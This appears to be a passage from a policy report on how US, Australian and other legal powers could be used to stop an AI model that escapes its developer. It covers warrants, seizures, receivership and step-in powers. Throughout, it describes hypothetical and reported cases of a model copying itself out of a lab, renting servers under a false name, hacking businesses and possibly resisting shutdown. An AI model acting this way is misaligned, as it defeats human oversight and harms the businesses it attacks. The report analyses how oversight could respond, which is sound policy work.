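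The directive defines a cyber incident as an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" computers, networks or the information on them. An escaped AI model would qualify, because the definition doesn't require a human attacker. But the directive gives no agency any new power over a private company.

No president appears to have published a replacement for PPD-41, but in 2021 Congress created a National Cyber Director in the White House to coordinate policy and major responses. In March 2025 Trump signed an order that shifts responsibility for preparing for and responding to incidents, including cyber attacks, towards the states, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. This shift makes more sense for hurricanes than for an AI system that could attack computers in every state at once.

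CISA had lost at least a third of its staff by March 2026, according to *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (Axios, 2026). It is now recruiting again. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reported in November that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance checks and that CISA planned at least 600 more hires. The agency still had only an acting director.

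Jay Clayton also became acting National Cyber Director in November, and intends to stay until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. He therefore coordinates intelligence, the AI task force and cyber policy. This could speed up decisions in an emergency, but only the FBI and federal prosecutors could apply to a judge for a warrant.

### One warrant for many machines

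A judge may issue a search warrant if there is probable cause to believe that a place contains evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. Under Rule 41 of the federal criminal rules, magistrate judges could once authorize searches only within their own districts, with a few exceptions. In 2013 a judge in Houston refused to let the FBI remotely search a computer whose internet address pointed to a foreign country, as Courthouse News reported.

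The Supreme Court sent Congress an amendment to the rule in April 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016), and the amendment took effect that December. The amended *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* let a single judge authorize remote searches outside the judge's district if somebody has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if agents are investigating a violation of 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), an anti-hacking provision, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

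The Justice Department's *Rule 41 changes ensure judge may consider warrants certain remote searches* argued that without the changes, agents fighting a large network of infected computers might need warrants from up to 94 districts. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, replied that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the particular place agents will search. CDT's *Issue Brief Proposed Changes Rule 41* (2016) also warned that a computer in an unknown location might be in another country.

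### The Exchange servers, 2021

In early 2021 hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. They left web shells, pieces of code that let them control the servers remotely. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March. At the end of the month, hundreds of American servers still had web shells, and the FBI thought most of the owners would never manage to remove them.

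On 9 April the FBI asked a magistrate judge in Texas for a warrant, without telling the servers' owners. In the affidavit, included in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant* (2021), the FBI relied on the five-district rule and argued that the web shells had damaged the servers by impairing their integrity. The warrant gave agents 14 days to copy each web shell as evidence and then send a command through it that made the server delete the shell. They were not allowed to copy anything else or otherwise change how the servers worked. The FBI had tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert.

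The government announced the operation on 13 April. The Justice Department (2021) said the FBI was trying to notify all the owners, by email or through their internet providers. It also warned them that the operation had not repaired the flaws in Exchange or removed any other hostile software.

Rule 41 allows agents to "seize or copy" information and doesn't mention deleting it. Schwarz argued in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* that the rule was a questionable basis for the operation. The Conversation's *The FBI is breaking into corporate computers to remove malicious code* raised the unresolved question of who would pay if the FBI damaged a private computer.

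### The Volt Typhoon routers, 2023–24

The government answered some of these objections in its next major case. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had infected hundreds of old Cisco and NetGear routers in American homes and small offices. It attacked critical infrastructure through them so that its traffic would seem to come from inside the United States.

A magistrate judge in Houston approved the warrant on 6 December 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, the FBI would find the routers by sending a command that only infected ones would answer, then instruct each one to delete the malware and block attempts at reinfection. The affidavit treats this as a seizure because the infected routers were tools of a crime and the FBI was taking them out of the hackers' control. It adds that the owners' innocence makes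 no difference. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that police with a warrant may search the property of people they don't suspect.

This stretches the ordinary meaning of "seize", but the owners were better off than if agents had taken their routers. They could also undo the blocking by restarting them, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The court let the FBI delay notifying owners for up to 60 days, and the government announced the operation on 31 January 2024.

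### What a court can make a company build

Agents with a warrant may still need help from a company's engineers. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to uphold an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The FBI couldn't do this without the company's help, and the burden was small because the company already used the same kind of recording device.

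In February 2016 the FBI asked for much more from Apple in order to open an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, two months earlier. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI try passcodes without the phone erasing its data. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It refused, arguing that the Act did not authorize such an order and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech.

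The FBI dropped the case on 28 March because someone else had found a way into the phone. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already refused a similar order in a drug case, although Apple could open that older phone without writing new software. He reasoned that courts couldn't use the All Writs Act to give the government a power that Congress had considered and not granted. No appeals court settled whether the Act allows such orders.

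A judge would therefore probably be willing to order a cloud provider to close an account or copy a disk, since providers do both routinely. Ordering a lab to build a tool for tracking down its escaped model would be closer to the Apple case. A judge might accept a heavier burden on the lab than on Apple, since the lab's own product would be causing the damage. But the Act only helps a court carry out business already before it, so the FBI would need a valid warrant first.

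### Military help at home

The military's best hackers work for Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. A related statute, 10 U.S.C. 275, requires the Pentagon to forbid its personnel from directly participating in searches, seizures and arrests. A Cyber Command team therefore couldn't carry out an FBI warrant.

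A civilian agency can also ask the Pentagon for support, and the defence secretary can lend it equipment and specialists while the agency stays in charge. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command. In July 2025 Minnesota's governor sent Guard cyber specialists to St Paul after an attack on the city's computers.

The Act arguably would not apply if soldiers removed a runaway AI system from a company's servers at the company's request, because they would be repairing computers rather than enforcing a law. The argument is stronger if nobody has committed a crime. But even if the Act did not apply, that would not give soldiers a right to enter over the owner's objection.

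Cyber Command has more freedom abroad. In 2018 Congress authorized it to disrupt continuing campaigns of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran in foreign networks, but a model that escaped from an American lab would not fit that description. A broader statute, 10 U.S.C. 394, lets the Pentagon conduct cyber operations to defend the United States when it has proper authorization, and mentions attacks by a foreign power only as one example. In 2020 Cyber Command reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers run by Russian-speaking criminals rather than a foreign government. The president could probably order it to act against an AI system running on a server abroad.

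### An escaped model on rented servers

Suppose a lab's model copies itself out of the lab, rents servers from an American cloud company under a false name, and starts breaking into other businesses.

The FBI's first problem is **whether there is a crime to investigate**. The main offence in section 1030(a)(5) requires that someone "intentionally causes damage", and the two lesser offences require intentional access. A court can't convict a model, and the lab's engineers didn't intend the break-ins. If the facts were already clear when agents applied for a warrant, they might have no violation to cite.

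In practice, investigators would usually apply for a warrant before the facts were clear. When Hugging Face went to the police in July, it didn't know whose model had attacked it, and a judge could easily have found probable cause to suspect a human hacker. Finding probable cause became much harder once OpenAI recognised its own agents. Investigators would then need evidence of some other crime, or that somebody at the lab had kept the system running after learning what it was doing. The rule on hidden computers wouldn't solve this problem, because it also requires activities related to a crime.

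Police can sometimes act without a warrant, even if no crime has been committed. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court let officers enter a home to protect people from imminent injury. That ruling might justify unplugging a server that was interfering with a hospital's ventilators, but it would be weak grounds for stopping a system that was only stealing data. Congress could close most of the gap by letting judges issue warrants against software that is damaging computers, whether or not anyone intended the damage.

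Consent can replace a warrant, but only from someone entitled to give it. The cloud company needs no warrant to close an account opened under a false name, and the model has no privacy rights to assert. The owner of a hacked server can let the FBI search it. If the model is still in the lab's rented account, the lab can consent to a full search. The provider probably can't consent on the lab's behalf, just as the hotel clerk in *Stoner v. California* (1964) couldn't consent to a police search of a guest's room. The provider can still cut off the servers if its contract allows. Agents can also require it to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order for them.

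Consent would probably matter more with copies of a frontier model than it did with the Exchange servers or the routers. A frontier model needs powerful chips that few homes or small offices have, so most copies would be in data centres, where officials could contact staff and ask for consent.

If the owners couldn't be reached and agents needed a mass warrant, the agents might also have to find a new way into each machine. In both earlier operations, the FBI sent commands through the hackers' own software, but an escaped model might offer no such channel. Agents would also have to work faster than in those operations. The Exchange warrant came more than five weeks after Microsoft published the flaws, and the Volt Typhoon warrant more than six months after the first public warning about the group. A capable system might also resist. In a 2024 operation against more than 200,000 devices, the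 hackers tried to stop the FBI and failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China State-Sponsored*.

An American warrant is much less useful if the servers are abroad. The Exchange and Volt Typhoon warrants covered only machines in the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad, but providing a copy doesn't stop the original from running. The provider could agree to switch the server off. A foreign provider would have to act voluntarily or on the orders of its own government.

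Police forces can coordinate such work. In an operation announced in January 2025, French authorities led the removal of PlugX, a Chinese spying program, from infected computers around the world. The FBI obtained warrants and deleted it from about 4,200 machines in the United States. The operation took months to prepare, but officials dealing with an AI system that was still copying itself would need foreign partners to act within hours.

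Trump created another option on 12 August 2026 with a memorandum directing agencies to let vetted private companies hack foreign criminal groups, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) reports that the companies must work under federal contract and that the memorandum doesn't change the anti-hacking laws. SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026) adds that the Justice Department must authorise operations that involve US residents. The programme would apply to an escaped model only if a foreign criminal group had taken control of it, because the model itself is not a criminal organisation.

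### Gaps in emergency planning

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how the federal government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies. In one, a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until it can no longer control the system. They recommended that, within 48 hours of spotting the warning signs, the government halt development, secure the model's weights and bring together AI and security experts. A warrant could help agents preserve a copy of the weights as evidence, but it doesn't order the company to stop research.

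Wasil and colleagues found gaps in detecting a threat, in passing the warning to the right officials and in responding.

Detection has only partly improved. Biden's reporting rules were considered a useful first step, although they didn't cover danger signs that a company noticed outside a formal test. Trump has since repealed them. California now requires some incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The federal government has not adopted the proposal to place permanent inspectors inside labs, like those it has at nuclear plants.

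According to the study, a junior official who heard of a dangerous system might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who didn't see the danger. Clayton's task force is the closest thing so far to the emergency office the study proposed. It gives officials an obvious person to call, but the administration has not published a plan for what he would do next.

The US government has made some progress on responding to AI incidents. CISA held two exercises with companies on AI security incidents in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about them. The Department of Homeland Security plans a centre where critical industries can share intelligence on AI threats, according to ExecutiveGov. In his June order, Trump told the Pentagon and CISA to prioritise defending government systems, as Lawfare noted. These measures mostly help potential victims and would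 do less to stop an attack at its source.

PPD-41 assigns a lead agency to each part of the response to a cyber incident, but no published federal plan appears to specify who decides that a lab's system must be stopped. There is also no public sign that the FBI, a lab and a cloud provider have practised shutting down such a system together while preserving its logs, although they could do so without any new law.

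## Taking over a company

In a takeover, someone other than a company's managers runs the company, whereas an FBI search of its computers under a warrant leaves them in charge. The US government has taken over railways, coal mines, a mail-order retailer and hundreds of failed banks, nearly always under a statute that Congress wrote for the purpose.

People who write about AI use several terms for this. The terms differ in who owns the company afterwards and who makes its decisions.

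| | Owner | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The shareholders | Officials, often through the existing managers | Officials return the company after the emergency |
| Receivership | The shareholders, who are paid last | An appointed receiver | A sale or a winding-up |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state | Only if the state sells |
| Equity stake | The state and other shareholders | The managers, subject to the state's votes or vetoes | The state sells its shares |
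| Soft nationalisation | The shareholders | The managers, within limits that officials set | No fixed end |

Some writers use "soft nationalisation" for a gradual increase in government control through smaller measures such as testing, licences, contract terms and board seats. They think it more likely than outright nationalisation, because buying and running a frontier lab would be very expensive and officials can get most of what they want for less money. In 2026 officials tested models, delayed one release and took two models offline without buying a share, which supports this view. But the term can make the government sound more powerful than it is. Each measure has its own legal limits, and even together they don't authorise an official to enter a data centre and switch off a server.

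### Railways, telegraphs and Montgomery Ward

In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of US railways, which were too congested to supply the war in Europe. He used a 1916 army funding law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the railways as a single network, mostly with their existing staff. In March 1918 Congress based the companies' compensation on their average operating income over three earlier years. The companies got their lines back in March 1920.

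Congress also authorised Wilson to take over the telegraph and telephone networks, and the Post Office ran them for a year from August 1918. South Dakota objected to the telephone rates the Post Office set. In *Dakota Central Telephone v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that Congress had given the president this power and that judges couldn't review whether he had used it wisely.

During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt's administration seized dozens of businesses, usually because a labour dispute threatened production. In 1943 Congress gave the president clear statutory power to seize plants, mines and other facilities that produced goods for the war effort. Montgomery Ward, which sold clothes and farm equipment through shops and by mail order, tested how far that power went. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied the War Labor Board over a union contract, and in April 1944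 two soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office.

The government soon returned the business, then seized Montgomery Ward properties in seven cities that December. A federal judge ruled that the statute didn't apply to Montgomery Ward, because it covered production and the company only distributed goods. An appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, and the Army returned the properties before the Supreme Court could rule. A frontier lab could make a similar argument today, because the surviving statutes refer to plants, mines, articles and materials. A data centre that sells access to a model doesn't obviously fit any of these terms.

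### Youngstown and the three categories

A few hours before US steelworkers were due to strike in April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, so little changed in the mills' daily operations.

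The government did not claim that any statute authorised its seizure of the steel mills. The Defense Production Act (DPA) then included a power to requisition property, but the government called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had neither. The Court also noted that Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow emergency seizures in labour disputes.

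Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. As Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had himself defended the seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941. He wrote in *Youngstown* that a judge can't treat an advocate's statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself". He divided presidential action into three categories:

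- When Congress has authorised an action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result probably depends more on events than on legal theory.
- When the president acts against Congress's express or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the lowest category, because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with the problem.

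If a president seized an AI lab under a statute and met its conditions, the seizure would fall in the top category, and the lab would probably lose in court. A seizure meant only to stop a dangerous system is harder to classify. The government would argue that it falls in the zone of twilight because Congress has never considered the question. The lab would reply that Congress has written several laws on seizing industrial plants, all with conditions that the president ignored.

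The FRONTIER Act would settle this against the president because it lets only the Commerce Secretary act against an imminent catastrophic risk. A presidential seizure on those grounds would fall into the lowest category. If Congress voted down a shutdown power, that would also weaken the government's case, much as the 1947 vote weakened Truman's. A bill that expires in committee is weaker evidence of what Congress wants.

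*Youngstown* may allow a president to seize a company in a graver emergency. Justice Harold Burton, who voted against Truman, stressed that the country did not face an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Tom Clark, also in the majority, thought the president had extensive emergency authority where Congress had not laid down a procedure. The three dissenters would have upheld even the steel seizure. Five of the nine justices were therefore at least open to presidential seizure in a worse crisis. An AI system that was disabling hospitals might qualify as such a crisis, but a lab's refusal to let inspectors in would not.

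### The seizure powers that survive

The DPA's requisition power expired in 1953, and Roosevelt's power to seize plants in labour disputes lapsed soon after the Second World War. The wartime power over transport systems is still in force, but it would be useless against an AI lab. Two powers over industrial plants are also still in force.

The first comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the president may order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company "refuses or fails" to fill the order on time, he may immediately take possession of its plant and have an agency operate it. Clark noted that earlier laws had required a refusal. A lab could therefore lose its plant even if it had tried to fill the order on time.

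For orders above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees of Congress and wait 60 days, during which the law allows either chamber to block the order. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), one chamber alone can't validly veto an executive decision, but the waiting period may still apply. An order for $200 million, the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI labs, would exceed the threshold.

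The other power, in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the president seize a plant that can make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" if its owner refuses a government order, with no 60-day wait. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to manage the military's AI supply during a war, so a court might have accepted that the wartime condition was met.

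Both powers would be awkward to use in a loss-of-control incident. Officials would first have to order something from the lab and wait for it to refuse or fail. They could then run the plant to produce what the government needed, but neither statute mentions taking a plant to shut it down. A president could order a safety tool with an impossible deadline and seize the lab for missing it, but a judge would probably recognise the order as a pretext.

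### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". For a permanent taking, this normally means the market value, which for a leading lab would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Only Congress can provide that much money. Justice William Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that only the branch that can pay for a seizure can authorise it.

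For a temporary seizure, the government usually owes a fair rent, but it can owe much more. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, and the owner lost its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for that loss too. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival within hours, so even a short seizure could be expensive.

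Ordering a company to stop work costs the government less than taking the company over. In 1942 the US government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful work. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. In 1952 the Court had also refused compensation for oil depots that the Army destroyed in Manila as Japanese troops approached. Officials who deleted a model's weights during an attack could cite the 1952 decision, provided the danger was as immediate as they believed.

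### Entering and operating a nuclear plant

Congress has written government takeover into law from the start for one dangerous technology, nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. This displaced few private owners, because the Manhattan Project had built the plants during the war. Frontier AI models, by contrast, were built by private companies, and officials became involved later.

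The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence but allowed the government to take them over in some cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now holds these powers. If it revokes a plant's licence, it can take possession of the plant and keep it running when the public needs its electricity. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, it can enter and operate a plant before going through the usual procedures. It must pay just compensation for using the plant.

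The commission appears never to have run a commercial reactor this way. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 it sent experts to Pennsylvania, but the utility's staff stayed at the controls. An operator's licence covers only particular reactors, so a government team couldn't simply take over the control room.

Congress could copy these provisions for AI. They would be most useful if hospitals or utilities relied on a model whose developer was no longer fit to run it. But officials would need people who understood the lab's systems. The commission has had decades to learn about reactors, which change much more slowly than AI models.

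### How regulators take over a bank

American officials take over companies most often through bank receivership. On Thursday 9 March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. California's regulator closed the bank the next day and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. By Monday a government-run successor was open under a new chief executive, and a private bank bought most of the business two weeks later.

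An FDIC receiver takes over all the powers of a bank's directors, officers and shareholders. Courts generally can't stop the receiver from using them, though the bank may challenge the appointment afterwards. A receiver with the same powers over an AI lab could consent to an FBI search on the lab's behalf, tell the cloud provider to cut off servers and order engineers to hand over logs, all without a warrant.

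Such speed depends on long preparation. Examiners have usually been inside the bank for years and know its books. Once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, the law normally requires regulators to appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days. Banks' premiums pay for the rescue fund, and other banks can take over ordinary loans and deposits fairly easily. Even then, regulators can be late. The Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had failed to act forcefully enough on Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses.

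AI has almost none of this. No federal examiners work inside the labs, there is no agreed way to measure when a company has lost control of a system, and the labs don't pay into a common fund. The natural buyer of a failed lab would be another lab, which would leave frontier AI in even fewer hands. The assets would be easier to secure, since a model's weights are a set of files. Customers can also manage without a model for a while, as Anthropic's did when Fable 5 went offline for over two weeks in June. Congress could therefore write a receivership law for AI, but a receiver without examiners' knowledge of the lab would still depend on its staff.

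### Staff who can leave

Those staff can resign. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, an anonymous former technical worker at a frontier lab, argues that a lab has no fixed recipe for a leading model and depends on a small number of researchers. Many of them are already rich, some joined for ideological reasons, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In the paper's thought experiment, officials force Anthropic to retrain Claude. The work takes twice as long as usual, senior researchers leave, followed by investors and customers, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

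This is a strong objection to seizing a lab in order to use it. Meta paid enormous sums for researchers from rival labs but, according to jhallard, still hadn't caught up in early 2026, which suggests that talent is hard to assemble even when recruits are willing.

A government that only wants to halt a system needs far less, because enough engineers only have to stay for the few days it takes to shut the system down. It doesn't matter much if the lab falls behind next year. Officials can't conscript the engineers, but they can offer them money, as the FDIC did when it offered Silicon Valley Bank's employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay. Most engineers would probably also want to stop a system that was attacking hospitals. Their cooperation is less certain if they think officials have invented the danger, or that the government plans to keep the model afterwards.

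### Buying a stake

A government can also gain influence by becoming a shareholder. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would take a 15% stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths for magnets. It later announced stakes of 10% in Trilogy Metals and 40% in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc, according to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026). Klaassen (2026) reported in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the federal government held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026.

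Earlier governments bought shares mainly to rescue companies. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* cites Continental Illinois, a bank rescued in 1984, and the carmaker GM, rescued during the financial crisis of 2008–09. Officials generally planned to hold such stakes only until the crisis passed. Klaassen describes the new stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy.

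The Pentagon's legal basis for buying a share in a company is doubtful. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Pentagon relied partly on Title III of the Defense Production Act for the MP Materials deal. Title III funds the expansion of supplies of critical goods, and some Pentagon officials objected that it normally supports loans, as Mining.com reported in *Billionaire turns Pentagon into Trump's defense investment wing*. Title III also lets the president make certain purchases "without regard" to limits in other laws. E&E News discusses this clause in *Trump's mineral megadeal is bypassing US laws*. But the clause covers purchases of industrial resources and critical technology, and a share in a company is neither.

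Press concludes that the Pentagon never stated a legal basis and that its likely justifications don't hold up. Later in September, Mueller (2026) reported in *'This pushes the boundaries'* on a legal opinion setting out the administration's rationale for more than half a dozen stakes. Intel's shareholders have sued over a similar deal, in which the government demanded equity in return for grants the company had received under Biden. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, welcomes the suit in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She thinks equity can be a useful tool but wants Congress to set the rules. The House bill to renew the DPA would restrict purchases that take the government's holding to a 15% threshold, according to *DPA Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (2026).

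The US government may take stakes in AI companies next. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A few weeks later, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

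A "golden share", which carries vetoes over particular decisions, would be more useful to the government than a 5% stake, which wouldn't let it order a company to shut down a model. The U.S. government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel, and a lab could agree to one that let officials halt a system. But if the government also owned ordinary shares, it would lose money whenever it stopped the lab's main product, which might make officials slower to act.

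### A single state project

Some people want the government to go further and run frontier AI itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that private owners shouldn't hold a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction.

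A single project could be easier to protect from foreign spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study that found that stopping determined states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. A single project could also stop all American frontier training at once, whereas OpenAI's pause in September 2026 left its rivals free to continue.

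Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but warns that a careless one could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. She proposes letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse new training runs, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

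The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control, arguing that every major technological revolution has prompted similar demands. A state monopoly would give up the rapid progress that competition between labs has produced. It might not slow a dangerous race either, because a secret project racing China would have its own reasons to ignore warnings. Such a project would also have fewer outsiders to catch its mistakes. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did and was free to announce it.

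The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. It had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, and critics thought safety suffered. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A state AI project would need the same separation before its first training run. Otherwise, the officials who had promised the president a working system would also decide whether to stop it.

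## Step-in powers in Australia, Britain, the European Union and China

A step-in power legally allows a government's own staff to deal with a problem inside a company's computers when the company can't or won't. The managers still run the rest of the company, and the officials leave when the emergency is over. No American statute gives officials such a power over an AI lab, but Australia has had one since 2021 for hospitals, banks, data centres and other critical infrastructure.

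### Australia's three steps

Australia's step-in power is in Part 3A of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*. Before using it, the home affairs minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it affects critical infrastructure or probably will. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and no existing regulatory system that could deal with the incident effectively. If a declared national emergency covers the incident, the minister doesn't have to establish the risk of serious harm separately.

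The minister can then authorise **directions to give information**. The secretary of the home affairs department, its most senior official, could use one to demand a company's logs. The company can't refuse on the grounds that the information might incriminate it, but prosecutors generally can't use what it hands over against it. A company that disobeys could face a penalty of roughly A$270,000, which is small for a frontier lab.

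**Directions to act** order a company to do something or to stop doing it. The minister can authorise one only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself and the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the person took all reasonable steps to comply. A company that complies is protected from damages claims, as under section 707 of the American Defense Production Act, and the Australian protection also covers its staff and contractors if they acted in good faith.

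The step-in power is an **intervention request**, in which the secretary asks the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to act on the computers. The secretary can make one only for a cyber security incident, and only if a direction to act wouldn't work and the companies responsible for the computers are collectively unwilling or unable to respond properly. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree.

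ASD's staff can then alter or delete programs and data, install software, disconnect machines from a network and remove them. They can demand entry to business premises and any help they reasonably need from the company. American courts never decided whether the FBI could demand this kind of help from Apple. If the company keeps ASD's staff out, police may force the doors, but the act does not authorise force against people. Neither the police nor ASD's staff can be sued or prosecuted for what they do under these powers.

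The act forbids "offensive cyber action" against anyone responsible for the incident, a ban Parliament probably aimed at foreign hackers. But when an AI system escapes its developer's control, the developer is arguably responsible, and its lawyers might say that deleting the model from its servers is an attack on the company. The government could reply that deleting the model is defensive because it removes the source of the damage, and that the act expressly lets ASD delete programs.

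A company normally gets 24 hours to comment before the minister authorises a direction to act or an intervention, but the minister can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the authorisation. In urgent cases, ministers can give their approvals orally and write them down within 48 hours. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and the minister can issue another when it expires.

Most of the scrutiny comes afterwards. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security must receive a copy of the authorisation within 48 hours. ASD's head must report to ministers within three months on what the agency did and how well it worked, and the secretary must report to parliament's intelligence committee. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that companies can't challenge these decisions under the main statute on judicial review. The High Court can still rule that a minister exceeded their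 legal powers, but probably not before ASD has finished.

There is no public sign that ministers have ever sent ASD into a company this way, but they could have done so without the public knowing, since none of these reports has to be published.

### Whether the act covers an AI lab

The act has no category for AI developers, which Rob Nicholls called a critical gap in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*. A lab is therefore more likely to come under the act through the data centres it uses. A data centre counts as critical infrastructure if it is used mainly to store or process important data for a government body or for the operator of other critical infrastructure, and its owner knows this. One that holds a large bank's customer records would probably qualify, but one devoted to training models probably wouldn't.

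Once an incident affects a critical asset, the minister's directions and intervention requests can also cover other assets in the listed sectors of the economy, which include commercial data processing. If a runaway AI system in an ordinary Sydney data centre were attacking a hospital's intensive care unit, the minister could probably act against the data centre as well as help the hospital.

The definition of a cyber security incident is a bigger problem. It covers unauthorised access to computers, but the act treats access as unauthorised when the "person" who causes it isn't entitled to cause it, and an AI agent isn't a person. The minister could argue that the developer caused the access by running the agent. That seems reasonable, though a developer that had forbidden the break-in would dispute it. According to Conventus Law, a 2024 amendment extended the other powers to all types of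 incident, so only the intervention request depends on this definition.

The Medicare portal might also have fallen outside these rules because systems the federal government owns don't count as critical infrastructure unless the minister declares them so or the rules list them.

### What Australia proposed in 2026

Ministers had already heard concerns that the act was weak on AI. Slay (2026), in *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, reported that most people she consulted thought the act wasn't equipped for emerging threats, including AI, and found broad support for extending it to AI services and the largest cloud providers. In July the government consulted on amendments that the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments* describes as a second tranche of reforms.

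Two of the Australian government's proposals would help in a loss of control of an AI system. According to Maddocks' *Will you be caught by an expanded SOCI for a new era?* (2026), the government proposed adding AI and automated systems to the definition of a cyber security incident, and covering data centres with a computing load of one megawatt or more. That threshold would include most commercial data centres, so officials would no longer have to work out whose data each one held.

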